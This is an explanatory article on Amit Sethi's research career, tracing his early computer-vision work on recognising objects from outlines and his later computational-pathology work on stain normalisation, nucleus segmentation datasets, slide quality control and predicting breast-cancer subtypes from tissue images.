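# Amit Sethi: career and work in computational pathology

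## Who is Amit Sethi, and how did he come to work on cancer images?

Amit Sethi is a professor of electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay (IIT Bombay), in Mumbai. He works in computational pathology, which uses software, today mostly machine learning, to analyse digitised microscope images of tissue or cells. He works mostly on images of cancer tissue. He heads the Medical Imaging, Deep Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab (MeDAL) and holds an adjunct post in pathology at the University of Illinois Chicago. He trained as an engineer, and his early research had almost nothing to do with medicine.

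Amit Sethi's homepage lists him as a professor, but his profiles on IRINS, a national network of Indian researchers' profiles, and Loop, the research network of the publisher Frontiers, list him as an associate professor. The homepage is probably right, since profiles like these tend to lag behind promotions and the publication data on IRINS stop at 2023. Those data start in 2002 and include 29 journal articles and 47 conference papers.

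### Recognising objects from their outlines

Sethi earned a BTech in electrical engineering at IIT Delhi, then a master's in general engineering and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. By 2002 he was working there on computer vision, the branch of computing that tries to get information about the world from pictures.

The problem was how to recognise a solid object from its outline alone. Many recognition systems of the time relied on patterns of brightness in the image, which works well for faces, cars and animals with distinctive coats. In *On Pencils of Tangent Planes and the Recognition of Smooth 3D Shapes*, Lazebnik, Sethi and colleagues (2002) pointed out that such a system may fail to tell a tiger from a tiger-skin rug, because the two have the same stripes and differ only in shape. Other objects have no useful markings,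 so the silhouette is the main remaining cue.

An object's silhouette changes with the viewpoint, so the group looked for a quantity that stays the same. When two cameras point at the same object, the straight line joining them is called the baseline. A plane can turn around this line, like a door on its hinge, until it just touches the object. The angles between the planes that do this depend only on the object and the line, so they don't change when either camera turns or slides along the line. Each camera can measure the angles by itself, because each of these planes appears in its image as a straight line that touches the object's outline and passes through the epipole, the point where the baseline crosses the image.

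The other camera's position is unknown, so the program has to try epipoles all over the image plane. For an outline γ and a trial epipole e, it computes a list of angles called the signature, S(γ, e) = (θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁), where n is the number of tangent lines. If a second outline γ′ shows the same object, the two signatures should match at the true pair of epipoles, so that S(γ, e) = S(γ′, e′).

A count of dimensions suggests that two unrelated outlines would rarely agree by accident. The possible epipoles fill a plane, so each outline traces out a two-dimensional surface in a space of m angles. Two such surfaces generally meet in a set of dimension 2 + 2 − m. With five or more angles, that number is negative, so the surfaces of two unrelated outlines should not meet.

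This works cleanly for transparent objects. Parts of a real object block others from view, so one camera may miss a grazing plane that the other sees, and symmetrical shapes can produce several matches. Lazebnik and colleagues partly addressed these problems by measuring every angle from one of the two outermost planes, which both cameras see whenever the baseline passes clear of the object. Measuring the angles also requires a calibrated camera, one whose magnification and image centre are known. Without calibration, the method uses cross-ratios, which need at least four tangent lines instead of the two needed for an angle. The computation was heavy for its day. For a synthetic picture of a rhinoceros, the group used a grid of 20,609 directions, and some of the resulting lists contained as many as 17 angles.

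In *Curve and Surface Duals and the Recognition of Curved 3D Objects* (2004), Sethi, Renaudie and colleagues developed a related signature for images taken under weak perspective, an approximation that holds when the camera is far away compared with the depth of the object. Sethi was first author this time, and the vision researcher Jean Ponce co-authored both papers. The team modelled each object by turning it in front of a camera, without needing to know how it had turned, and combined the signatures of all its silhouettes. The program then compared the outline in a new photograph, taken from another angle, with the combined signature of each stored object.

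Little of this geometry applies to pathology. A tissue section is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so there is no second viewpoint to reconcile. Pathologists also rely heavily on colour and texture, which the outline papers did not use.

### Feedback between vision modules

Sethi's doctoral thesis was on computer vision rather than cancer images. Thomas Huang, a senior figure in image processing, chaired his committee. Vision systems usually worked in a fixed sequence: one module found edges and blobs, the next grouped them into objects, and another followed the objects from frame to frame. Later modules could not correct earlier ones. If the first module merged two people crossing paths into a single blob, the tracker kept that mistake, even if a later module had good evidence that two people were present.

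In *Interaction Between Modules in Learning Systems for Vision Applications*, Sethi (2006) described the shortcomings of systems of this kind that he had worked on for object recognition and for tracking several people at once. He then proposed a design in which information passes in both directions between levels and sideways between the high-level modules.

The design is a looser form of factor graph. An ordinary factor graph has two kinds of node: variables, which stand for unknown quantities such as a person's location or identity, and functions, which each score how well a few of those variables fit together. Multiplying the scores gives the plausibility of a whole interpretation, p(x) ∝ ∏ fₐ(xₐ). Sethi replaced the functions with lightly modified versions of vision modules that researchers had already built for single tasks. A module can join the graph if its inputs and outputs match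 variables there.

The scheme draws on two further ideas. The first is a product of experts, in which several models each assign a probability to an interpretation and the system multiplies them, so a near-zero probability from any one model is enough to rule the interpretation out. The second is the "free energy" view of the EM algorithm, a standard way to fit a model with hidden quantities by alternately estimating those quantities and refitting the model. On this view, both steps improve a single score, which justifies partial updates as well as complete ones. The scheme is attractive in practice because it reuses existing parts, but it presumably loses some of the mathematical guarantees of a true factor graph, because a tracker built for another purpose may not output a proper probability.

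A year later, Sethi, Rahurkar and Huang (2007) applied the framework to home-care cameras in *Event Detection Using "Variable Module Graphs" for Home Care Applications*. They divided the task into detecting a person, tracking and recognising them, and analysing their path. After training, the system raises an alarm when it detects anomalous behaviour. This was the closest his work of the period came to medicine, though it was still a surveillance problem.

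### Consulting, Guwahati and the turn to cancer

After Illinois, Sethi worked in the Chicago offices of ZS Associates, a management consulting firm. *Dr. Amit Sethi*, a short biography from the online-education company Great Learning, says he spent "many years" there. Unless the job overlapped with his doctorate, it can't have lasted more than about five years, because his thesis dates from 2006 and he reportedly joined IIT Guwahati, in north-eastern India, in February 2011. His projects at ZS reportedly covered various industries, so although the firm does much of its business with drug companies, this is only weak evidence that his interest in medicine began there.

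It looks more likely that Sethi came to cancer images at IIT Guwahati. He was an assistant professor there, reportedly until January 2017, and worked on machine learning, computer vision and cognitive psychology. His adjunct post in the Chicago pathology department reportedly dates from April 2014, three years into the job. Coursalytics' *Amit Sethi*, an entry in a directory of executive courses, lists a 2015 talk at IIT Guwahati's Techniche festival called "Dr. Algorithm will see you now", which suggests he was speaking publicly about medical AI by then. If these dates are right, his link with pathologists began before he spoke publicly about the subject or at about the same time, and it probably did more to bring him to cancer images than anything in his training. The dates are second-hand, though, and Sethi might give a different account. He moved to IIT Bombay in 2017, reportedly in July.

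### From a biopsy to a set of patches

A doctor removes a small piece of suspicious tissue, called a biopsy. Laboratory staff fix it in formalin to stop decay, embed it in paraffin wax, cut slices about four thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. The slices are almost colourless, so staff dye them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H and E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink.

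A scanner then photographs the slide at microscope resolution to produce a whole-slide image. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square becomes an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion in total. Most neural networks cannot process that many at once, so software cuts the image into patches, small squares of perhaps 256 or 512 pixels a side, and must then combine the results from thousands of patches into one answer for the patient.

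The same tumour can look quite different at two hospitals. Dyes vary by maker and batch, tissue slices vary in thickness, and laboratories stain them for different lengths of time. Scanners have different lamps, lenses and sensors, and each manufacturer corrects colour in its own way. Pathologists adjust to these differences almost without noticing, but a network trained on one hospital's slides may not, so its accuracy can fall at another hospital. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for this kind of difference between training data and later data.

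### MeDAL and its collaborators

Sethi's lab, MeDAL-IITB, shares code on its GitHub page, *MEDAL IITB*. One fast program normalises colour, making slides from different laboratories look more alike. Another finds the lungs in chest X-rays by segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object. In tissue images, the objects are usually cell nuclei. A third program looks for mutations in the BRAF gene, which are common in thyroid cancer, using only H and E slides.

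The BRAF program relies on weak supervision. In pathology, this usually means that the network is given one label for a whole slide, such as "mutated", and nobody marks the regions that show it. This saves pathologists work, but the network has to learn which patches matter. The slides still need labels, and these are sometimes wrong because pathologists disagree with one another and laboratory tests give wrong results. Errors in the training labels are called label noise.

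An engineering department has no patients, so slides, expert labels and medical histories have to come from hospitals. One of Sethi's main partners is Peter Gann, at the University of Illinois Chicago, where Sethi has his adjunct post. Another is Swapnil Rane, a pathologist at Tata Memorial Centre, the large cancer hospital in Mumbai. Both are listed as co-authors in *Mr Nikhil Kurian*, the University of Adelaide's staff profile of a researcher who took his doctorate at IIT Bombay. Kurian, Gann and Sethi published a paper in 2025 on luminal A breast cancer, a common and usually slow-growing type. Rane, Kurian and Sethi co-wrote a 2023 paper with others on quality control, which in pathology means catching defects such as blurred scans and folded tissue before the images reach a model. These defects can make an image out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and many networks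 will return a confident answer anyway.

Kurian, who had earlier earned a master's degree at IIT Gandhinagar, is now at Adelaide, in Australia. He is the first author of the luminal A paper, and Sethi is the last author, which in this field is normally the senior researcher.

On his homepage, Sethi asks IIT Bombay students who want a project to talk to his doctoral students and learn machine learning and PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, before they approach him. He expects students who join to spend a few hours in the lab every week, because he thinks people who work in isolation seldom make good progress. He does not take interns from other institutions because he says he is already overwhelmed, and he points them to the lectures and assignments of an online course instead.

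## What did his group build to make tissue images usable by software?

Between 2016 and 2025, Sethi and his collaborators worked on evening out the colours of slides, finding cells, discarding useless regions and supplying labelled examples, all of which are needed before a network can predict anything about a patient. Other researchers have widely adopted their colour method and nuclear datasets, but later tests have found faults in both.

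### Matching stain colours

*Structure-Preserving Color Normalization and Sparse Stain Separation for Histological Images* (Vahadane, Peng and colleagues, 2016) presented a method for correcting colour differences between images from different laboratories and scanners. Sethi was a co-author, and Nassir Navab of the Technical University of Munich was the last author. Methods designed for ordinary photographs did not account for how dyes behave in tissue and could distort the colours. The new method estimates how much of each dye is at each pixel, keeps those amounts, and changes only the colours of the dyes.

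A scanner records how much red, green and blue light passes through the slide, but this light doesn't decrease in proportion to the amount of dye. If one layer of dye lets half the light through, two layers let a quarter through. The program therefore converts each intensity I to an optical density, V = log(I₀/I), where I₀ is the intensity of clear glass (255 in the original program). Two layers of dye then have twice the density of one.

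Next, the program approximates the whole image as V ≈ WH. W holds the colour of each dye, as a density in red, green and blue, and H holds the amount of each dye at every pixel. The program looks for the W and H that minimise

‖V − WH‖² + λ × (the sum of all the amounts in H)

with no negative numbers in either, since a slide cannot hold less than no dye. The added penalty favours solutions in which each pixel contains mostly one dye, which is how most tissue behaves. Its weight, λ, is 0.1. Each dye's colour must also have length 1, because otherwise the program could escape the penalty by shrinking H and enlarging W to compensate.

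For example, a purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 131, 104 and 187 has densities of about 0.67, 0.90 and 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the program has estimated haematoxylin's colour on this slide as (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) and eosin's as (0.07, 0.99, 0.11), one unit of haematoxylin and 0.2 units of eosin reproduce the pixel almost exactly.

Now suppose that on the reference slide, which a pathologist has chosen for its good staining, the two colours are (0.55, 0.76, 0.35) and (0.10, 0.97, 0.22). The program rescales each dye so that its 99th-percentile amount matches the reference. If this raises haematoxylin by a fifth and leaves eosin alone, the new densities are

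1.2 × (0.55, 0.76, 0.35) + 0.2 × (0.10, 0.97, 0.22) = (0.680, 1.106, 0.464).

Converting back with I = 255 × e^(−V) gives 129, 84 and 160, a darker and slightly redder purple. The same rescaling applies to every pixel, so the pattern of light and dark stain across the tissue stays the same.

Vahadane and colleagues found that their estimated stain amounts matched the ground truth more closely than those of competing methods, and that pathologists preferred the resulting images. The paper has 666 citations in Scopus.

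In *Fast GPU-Enabled Color Normalization for Digital Pathology*, Ramakrishnan, Anand and Sethi (2019) also reported two conspicuous errors in the method. It sometimes swapped the two dyes, because nothing in the equation identifies which colour is haematoxylin, and it could tint the empty background when the glass was not perfectly white. They fixed the tint by estimating the brightness of clear glass separately for each slide and colour channel, and they reduced swaps by comparing the dyes' red and blue components instead of blue alone. Their software estimates the dye colours once per slide from a sample of patches, and it processes an image of five billion pixels in a few minutes. The software company Kitware later added the method to the Insight Toolkit, a free library for medical imaging, as it describes in *New Insight Toolkit (ITK) module for Structure Preserving Color Normalization*.

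A recent comparison was much less favourable. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2025) sent sections of the same skin, kidney and colon samples to 66 laboratories in 11 countries and tested eight ways of evening out the colour differences. The 2016 method preserved structure best, with similarity scores of at least 0.967 out of 1, but it was the worst at matching colour. On all three tissues, its output was further from the reference colours than the untouched slides. It usually turned the white background pink and completely removed haematoxylin's blue. Simple histogram matching, which adjusts the overall spread of colours in an image, did best on most measures.

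The software may have caused part of the problem. Khan and colleagues used another programmer's version of the method, and the pink background resembles the fault that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had fixed. Khan's group also processed whole tissue sections at once, and a large area of pale background can distort the estimate of the dye colours. But many users probably rely on third-party code too, so they should check the output by eye before training a model on it.

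### Separating touching nuclei

Pathologists judge tumours partly by the size, shape and crowding of their nuclei. In dense tumours the nuclei touch, and they can also overlap because a tissue slice has some thickness. A network that labels each pixel only as nucleus or background can get nearly every pixel right and still return a clump of ten nuclei as one large object.

In 2017 Neeraj Kumar, Sethi and four colleagues published a dataset and a neural network for this problem. The network classifies each pixel as the inside of a nucleus, its boundary, or background. A thin line of boundary pixels separates the insides of touching nuclei, so the program can count them and expand each one back out to its edge. The boundary class also helps in training, because very few pixels lie between touching nuclei and a network with only two classes is penalized little for getting them wrong.

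The dataset has 30 images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large open US archive of cancer slides with matching genetic and clinical data. *Deformable multi-level feature network applied to nucleus segmentation* reports that they contain 21,623 outlined nuclei. Kumar and colleagues wanted methods that worked on unfamiliar organs, so they required some test images to come from organs absent from the training set. *CIA-Net* (2019), for example, uses four images each of breast, kidney, liver and prostate for training, and tests on two more of each plus two each of bladder, colon and stomach.

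They also introduced a score, the aggregated Jaccard index (AJI). For each real nucleus Gᵢ, the scoring program finds the predicted nucleus Pᵢ that matches it best, meaning the one with the largest shared area relative to the area the two cover together. It then computes

AJI = Σ|Gᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / (Σ|Gᵢ ∪ Pᵢ| + Σ|Pₖ|)

where the Pₖ are predictions that match no real nucleus. Suppose a real nucleus covers 100 pixels and the prediction covers 90, of which 80 overlap. The two together cover 110 pixels. If the network also invents a 40-pixel nucleus elsewhere, the score is 80/(110 + 40) = 0.53.

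The score also penalises merging. If the software marks two touching nuclei of 100 pixels each as a single 200-pixel blob, a measure based only on nucleus versus background gives a perfect 1. The AJI compares each nucleus with the whole blob, so it gives (100 + 100)/(200 + 200) = 0.5.

In 2018 Kumar, Sethi and two colleagues turned the dataset into a competition called MoNuSeg, which drew 32 teams and used the 30 images for training and 14 new ones for testing. In *A Multi-Organ Nucleus Segmentation Challenge*, the organisers reported that more than half the teams that finished beat an earlier baseline, and that several of the best methods compared favourably with an individual human annotator. The winning AJI was about 0.70, judging by *Computer‐extracted features of nuclear morphology in hematoxylin and eosin images*, a colon cancer study whose own network matched that score on the same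 data. According to *Accurate Segmentation of Nuclear Regions with Multi-Organ Histopathology Images*, the winners used a network that focused on contours, but it missed small nuclei and split large ones.

A score of 0.70 is better than it sounds, because people disagree about where nuclei end. Mahbod, Woitek and Shen (2026), in *NucEval*, cite a dataset of frozen tissue on which two annotators' work had an AJI of only 0.54. When one annotator repeated the work, the two attempts had an AJI of 0.62. Those images are unusually crowded, though, so these figures aren't an upper limit for MoNuSeg.

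In a second competition, MoNuSAC, teams had to outline each nucleus and name the cell's type. Verma, Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe the competition in *MoNuSAC2020*. The dataset has more than 46,000 nuclei in images of breast, kidney, lung and prostate tissue from 71 patients at 37 hospitals. The competition drew 170 registrations, but only 13 teams reached the final leaderboard, according to its page on the contest website Grand Challenge. Other researchers later found a bug in the scoring program, but it did not change the ranking.

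Mahbod and colleagues found another problem in both competitions. Where two nuclei overlap, the answer key assigns the shared pixels to whichever nucleus comes last in the annotation file, so the order in which someone drew the outlines can affect a team's score. They rescored four leading MoNuSAC entries, leaving out ambiguous regions and a thin strip around each nucleus and giving more weight to images with many nuclei. Closely matched entries changed places, so small gaps on these leaderboards mean little.

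The datasets are now mostly used as parts of larger collections. *Dataset of Segmented Nuclei in Hematoxylin and Eosin Stained Histopathology Images* (2020) combined the 2017 images with other real and synthetic ones to train a model that outlined nuclei in more than 5,000 whole slides. In *NucFuseRank*, Torbati, Meshcheryakova and colleagues (2026) trained two modern networks on each of ten hand-labelled datasets and tested them on a mixture of all ten. MoNuSeg ranked third and MoNuSAC eighth, although MoNuSAC supplied more than four times as many training patches.

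Networks trained on MoNuSAC found only about half the nuclei in the mixed test set. This may be because MoNuSAC labels just four cell types, so networks learn to treat other cells as background. Both datasets are still useful in combination. When Torbati and colleagues pooled nine of the ten datasets, one network scored 63.9%, up from 55.7% with the best-ranked dataset alone.

That score is panoptic quality, which has overtaken the AJI as the usual main measure. A match counts only if the shared area is more than half of the combined area. The score adds up shared area divided by combined area for each match, then divides the total by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed nuclei. In the earlier example, this gives (80/110)/(1 + ½) = 0.48. Every nucleus counts equally, while in the AJI large nuclei count for more. The AJI remains common as a second measure, and *NuSeC*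 (2025), a breast cancer dataset, still uses it.

Torbati and colleagues also tested colour normalisation, which the MoNuSeg organisers had listed as helpful. They used different methods from the 2016 one, and the average score fell slightly, from 48.1% to 47.5%. Scores fell on four datasets, including MoNuSeg, and rose on three. Modern networks may already handle much of the variation in colour, so the extra step isn't always worth it.

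### Filtering out useless regions

Whole slides contain fat, folds, air bubbles, pen marks and blurred patches, which a weakly supervised network can accidentally learn to associate with the diagnosis. In *Efficient Quality Control of Whole Slide Pathology Images with Human-in-the-loop Training* (2024, first published in 2023), Patil, Diwakar and colleagues built a filter called HistoROI to remove them. It sorts patches into epithelium (the lining tissue where most cancers begin), stroma (supporting tissue), lymphocytes (immune cells), fat, artefacts and a miscellaneous class.

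A slide yields around 40,000 patches, far too many to label one at a time. The group ran every patch through the early layers of a network trained on everyday photographs, which respond to local texture, and sorted the patches into 32 clusters. An expert looked at 25 patches from each cluster. If all 25 showed the same kind of tissue, the whole cluster received that label. The program pooled the mixed clusters and divided them again, and the group discarded whatever was still mixed, generally less than 5% of a slide.

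Each slide took about 15 minutes to label, so fifty slides took about 12 or 13 hours and produced 2.17 million labelled patches. Labelling this quickly introduces label noise. If 5% of a cluster belongs to the wrong class, a random sample of 25 patches will still show no errors about 28% of the time.

To decide what to label next, the group trained a first model on 20 slides and ran it on all 503 slides in the collection. People then reviewed the results and picked slides on which the model had done badly, since these probably differed from the slides used to train it. They labelled ten of them, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle until they had 50 labelled slides. Ranking slides automatically by the model's uncertainty would save more time but could miss slides on which the model was confident but wrong.

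Patil and colleagues then tested whether filtering helped a standard weakly supervised network detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network ranks a random cancerous slide above a random normal one. Over ten training runs, the mean AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.90 and the median from 0.87 to 0.92. The abstract reports a rise from 0.88 to 0.92, which appears to pair the old mean with the new median and is twice the actual rise in the mean. Colour normalisation made no significant difference.

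The AUC for telling two types of cancer apart on lung slides rose from 0.88 to 0.93. This time the group filtered only the test slides, to imitate a hospital sending uncurated images to a finished model. They had deliberately chosen test slides with many artefacts, so an ordinary hospital might see a smaller gain.

The group also compared HistoROI with HistoQC, an established quality-control program, on 93 slides from four organs. HistoROI matched the hand-drawn tissue areas better on 65 of them, and its mean overlap score was 0.87, against 0.83 for HistoQC. It was worse at spotting pen marks because only one training slide had any. It labelled 77% of colon tissue patches correctly despite having trained only on breast tissue, but it often mistook mucus for stroma. Another limitation is that it gives each patch only one label. When the group kept only patches labelled epithelium, accuracy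 on the lymph nodes fell because it had labelled some patches with both cancer cells and lymphocytes as lymphocytes.

### Mouth cells from ten hospitals

Patil and Sethi both worked on a more recent project that uses loose cells instead of tissue slices. In *A Cytology Dataset for Early Detection of Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, Jain, Pati and colleagues (2025) collected brush samples from 234 people at ten tertiary hospitals in India between May 2023 and September 2024. Up to 90% of patients with stage I oral cancer survive, but almost half of cases are found at stage III or IV, when five-year survival is 5–20%. A brush sample is cheaper and less invasive than a surgical biopsy, so it could suit clinics that have no pathologist.

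A doctor rubs the lesion with a brush until it bleeds slightly, then spreads the cells on at least two glass slides. One goes into ethanol for the Papanicolaou (Pap) stain, which is also used in cervical screening. The others dry in air for the May-Grünwald-Giemsa (MGG) stain. At least two experts assessed each slide and settled disagreements by discussion. The collection has 368 slides, 184 with each stain. It is free to download, in keeping with Sethi's call for open Indian health data.

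For the detailed labels, a pathologist chose about five regions per slide, each 2,048 pixels square. Annotators then outlined every nucleus in those regions and graded it from I to IV. Grades III and IV counted as cancerous at the whole-slide level. Each region took around 15 minutes, and the work took more than 200 hours in all. The annotators labeled 39,246 nuclei, about half of them grade I.

Some of the paper's counts don't agree. It gives 858 regions from 168 slides in one place and 867 from 162 in another. The patients in the four diagnostic categories add up to 239 instead of 234, and the slides to 380 instead of 368. Anyone using the data would need to recount from the files.

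Using slides from many hospitals matters because of domain shift. If most of the cancer slides came from one hospital whose stain ran slightly green, a network could score well by detecting green, then fail on slides from other hospitals. Jain and colleagues therefore split the data by hospital, with six for training, two for validation and two for testing, so that the test slides come from hospitals not used in training or validation.

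However, the ten hospitals are less varied than they might appear. Three of them supplied 70% of the patients, and one supplied a single patient. All ten followed the same staining instructions, and the scanners all came from one manufacturer. A model that does well on this test could still make errors on slides from a clinic with different staining procedures and scanners.

The team trained four standard networks as baselines. HoVerNet had the highest AJI, at 0.75. Its F-score for detecting nuclei was 0.84 out of 1, a measure that balances missed nuclei against false ones. F-scores for grading were far lower, at 0.55 for grade I, 0.23 for II, 0.16 for III and 0.19 for IV. These figures come from the validation hospitals, not the test ones.

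Grade IV scored lower than grade II with all four networks despite having more labelled nuclei, so the shortage of examples that Jain and colleagues cite can't fully explain the low scores for grades III and IV. The higher grades may be harder to tell apart, or their nuclei may come from too few patients. These baselines can find cells in a brush sample but can't yet pick out the dangerous ones reliably enough for screening.

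## Can a routine slide reveal a tumour's genetics and likely course?

Some cancer drugs work only against tumours with a particular mutation or too much of a particular protein, so doctors order molecular tests before prescribing them. These tests can be slow and expensive, and many need a sample that is mostly tumour. H and E slides are already routine in cancer diagnosis, and genetic changes can alter how cells look. In melanoma, for example, cells with a BRAF mutation tend to be larger, rounder and more pigmented, as Murchan, Ó’Brien and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics*. A neural network might learn to recognise such changes, including some that pathologists miss, and predict the test result from the slide alone.

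### Early predictions of HER2 and BRAF

Sethi's group tried this with HER2, a growth-promoting protein that some breast cancers make in excess. Drugs such as trastuzumab work against these cancers but are expensive and useless against most others. In *Deep learning to estimate human epidermal growth factor receptor 2 status*, Anand, Kurian and colleagues (2020) trained their system on just 26 tumours from one hospital. One network found the nuclei, a second discarded those outside the tumour, and a third classified each remaining nucleus as HER2-positive or negative. The system then used the share of positive nuclei to determine the patient's HER2 status.

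The AUC was 0.82 on 26 other tumours from the same hospital and 0.76 on 45 tumours from TCGA. At 0.76, the system ranks a HER2-negative tumour above a positive one about a quarter of the time, which is too often for choosing a drug. The test at the original hospital was also easier than real practice, because the group left out tumours with borderline HER2 results.

These scores are typical for HER2. Farahmand, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) reached 0.81 on TCGA slides in *Deep learning trained on hematoxylin and eosin tumor region of Interest*. A review, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* by Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026), reports most HER2 results between 0.70 and 0.90. Results for the oestrogen receptor, another protein that guides treatment, range from 0.89 to 0.97, so HER2 status seems to be less visible on a slide.

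The group then turned to thyroid cancer. BRAF mutations occur in 40–60% of papillary thyroid cancers, the most common kind of thyroid cancer, according to Jesinghaus, Hartmann and colleagues in *Deep learning discovers new morphological features while predicting genetic alterations*. Pathologists know a cell appearance that strongly suggests the most common BRAF mutation, but in one series almost a third of the tumours with little or no sign of this appearance still had the mutation. In *Weakly supervised learning on unannotated hematoxylin and eosin stained slides*, Anand, Yashashwi and colleagues trained a weakly supervised network to predict the mutation and reported high accuracy.

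### Measuring the purity of a tumour

HER2 and BRAF predictions give one answer for a whole tumour, but a tumour can be a mixture. Sethi's longest-running project on this problem, with Peter Gann, concerns luminal A, the breast cancer subtype with the best outlook. A test called PAM50 measures the activity of 50 genes in a tumour and assigns it to the subtype whose average profile is nearest. A tumour only slightly nearer to luminal A than to luminal B gets the same label as one that closely matches luminal A. The researchers suspected that these ambiguous tumours were admixed, meaning they contained some cancer of another subtype, and that their patients did worse.

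In *Quantification of intrinsic subtype ambiguity in Luminal A breast cancer*, Kumar, Zhao and colleagues (2019) divided each tumour's distance from the luminal A average by its distance from the nearest other subtype. A tumour 4 units from luminal A and 8 from the nearest other subtype scores 0.5. If the second distance were 5, it would score 0.8 and be more ambiguous. They used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how genes vary together within a subtype. Among 674 luminal A cases in METABRIC, a large breast cancer collection, the most ambiguous third had larger tumours and higher grades. Luminal B was the nearest other subtype for 65% of them.

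The team later replaced the 50 genes with 11,379. In *Quantification of subtype purity in Luminal A breast cancer predicts clinical characteristics*, Kumar, Gann and colleagues (2023) looked for the matrices A, B and S that minimise

‖X − AS‖² + λ‖L − BS‖²

with no negative numbers in any of them. X holds the activity of every gene in every patient, A holds a small number of typical gene patterns, and S holds the amount of each pattern in each patient. This first part resembles the group's stain-separation equation, with gene patterns in place of dyes. The second part makes the patterns useful for predicting L, the known PAM50 labels, and λ sets how much that matters. For each patient, BS gives four numbers, which the program rescales to add up to 1. A tumour might come out as 70% luminal A, 15% luminal B, 10% HER2 and 5% basal, the fourth main subtype.

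Across 1,178 luminal A cases from METABRIC and TCGA, estimated ten-year survival was 76% in the purest quarter and 58% in the most admixed quarter. The death rate in the admixed group was 2.08 times the rate in the pure group. This hazard ratio fell to 1.70 (95% interval 1.24 to 2.31) after adjustment for age, tumour size and stage. Survival also seemed to depend on the type of admixture, as it was not clearly shorter in patients whose tumours were mixed mainly with basal cancer.

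Both methods need a gene-expression test on a bulk sample, so neither can show where in the tumour the other subtype is.

### Teaching a network to recognise luminal A

In *Deep Learning Predicts Subtype Heterogeneity and Outcomes in Luminal A Breast Cancer*, Kurian, Gann and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the mixture from H&E slides instead. They started with 680 TCGA cases that had good scans, 296 of them luminal A, and ranked them by purity with the 2023 factorisation. They trained the network on the purest luminal A tumours and the purest tumours of the other three subtypes, because most patches from a pure tumour should match its label.

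A pathologist marked the tumour regions on the slides, avoiding artefacts and areas of mostly supporting tissue. The program cut these regions into patches 512 pixels square, about an eighth of a millimetre across, and labelled each patch as luminal A or not, according to its slide. The 94 training cases yielded about 133,000 patches. The team used them to fine-tune KimiaNet, a network that other researchers had trained on tissue from many organs. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new data, which usually needs far fewer examples than training one from scratch.

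Some of the patch labels were bound to be wrong, because even a fairly pure tumour can contain areas that look like another subtype. Networks normally learn by minimising cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a network may memorise wrong labels to avoid it. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) offers a milder penalty:

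(1 − p^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1.

When q is close to 0, this loss is almost the same as cross-entropy. At larger values, it multiplies each patch's usual influence on training by p^q. If q is 0.7, a patch keeps about 93% of its influence when the network gives its label a probability of 90%, but only about 4% when that probability is 1%.

Sethi's group adapted this penalty to individual samples in *Sample Specific Generalized Cross Entropy for Robust Histology Image Classification* (Kurian, 2021). Their version uses the early rounds of training to identify suspect labels and gives them less weight later. But a correctly labelled patch with an unusual appearance can be mistaken for a mislabelled one, so it may also be given less weight.

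The team also chose the network's settings by how closely the share of luminal A patches tracked the luminal A proportion from the gene data, rather than by the usual criterion of how many validation cases the network classified correctly. This suits a network that has to measure a mixture.

A new tumour's score is the percentage of its patches that the network classifies as luminal A. If the network classifies 420 of 1,000 patches that way, the score is 42%. This is less than half, so the tumour counts as admixed even though PAM50 classifies it as luminal A. With 510 such patches, it would count as pure. The program can also colour each patch on the slide to show where the other subtype seems to be.

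### How well the score matched the genes

The network correctly classified all 50 pure cases held out for the first test. These were the easiest cases by design, and with only 50 of them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. Kurian and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier network's 62% accuracy on pure cases, but that network had to choose among four subtypes instead of two.

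The second test used 230 luminal A tumours of every degree of purity. The team compared the image score with the gene-based proportion using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the cases the same way and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.52, so the image score matches the gene measure only loosely. Some of the disagreement may come from the gene measure, because a bulk sample can miss part of a tumour's variety.

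Tumours with lower image scores also showed more signs of aggressive disease. In the lowest-scoring quarter of tumours, 38% were high-risk on MammaPrint, a commercial gene test, compared with 2% in the highest-scoring quarter. A third of the lowest-scoring quarter were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, compared with 8% of the highest. The score was not clearly related to whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes.

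These links suggest that the network has learned something real about the tumours, but doctors can already get some of this information in other ways. Pathologists grade tumours from the same slides, and 37% of the lowest-scoring group were HER2-positive on standard tests. To be useful in a clinic, the score would have to improve predictions that already take grade and HER2 into account.

### How strong is the survival result?

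An estimated 78.8% of patients with pure tumours were free of progression after ten years, compared with 57.2% of those with admixed tumours. The hazard ratio for progression was 2.18, but its 95% interval, 0.98 to 4.82, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. A separate test of the survival curves gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 cut-off. The evidence is borderline, and the team acknowledges that the modest number of cases limits its precision.

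The hazard ratio was 1.76 for the first three years (interval 0.47 to 6.68) and 3.11 after that (1.09 to 8.89). These intervals overlap so much that the study can't show that the effect grows with time. The methods section doesn't mention a three-year cut, so the team may have chosen it after seeing the curves. They do have a biological argument for a late effect, since hormone-sensitive breast cancers often come back after many years.

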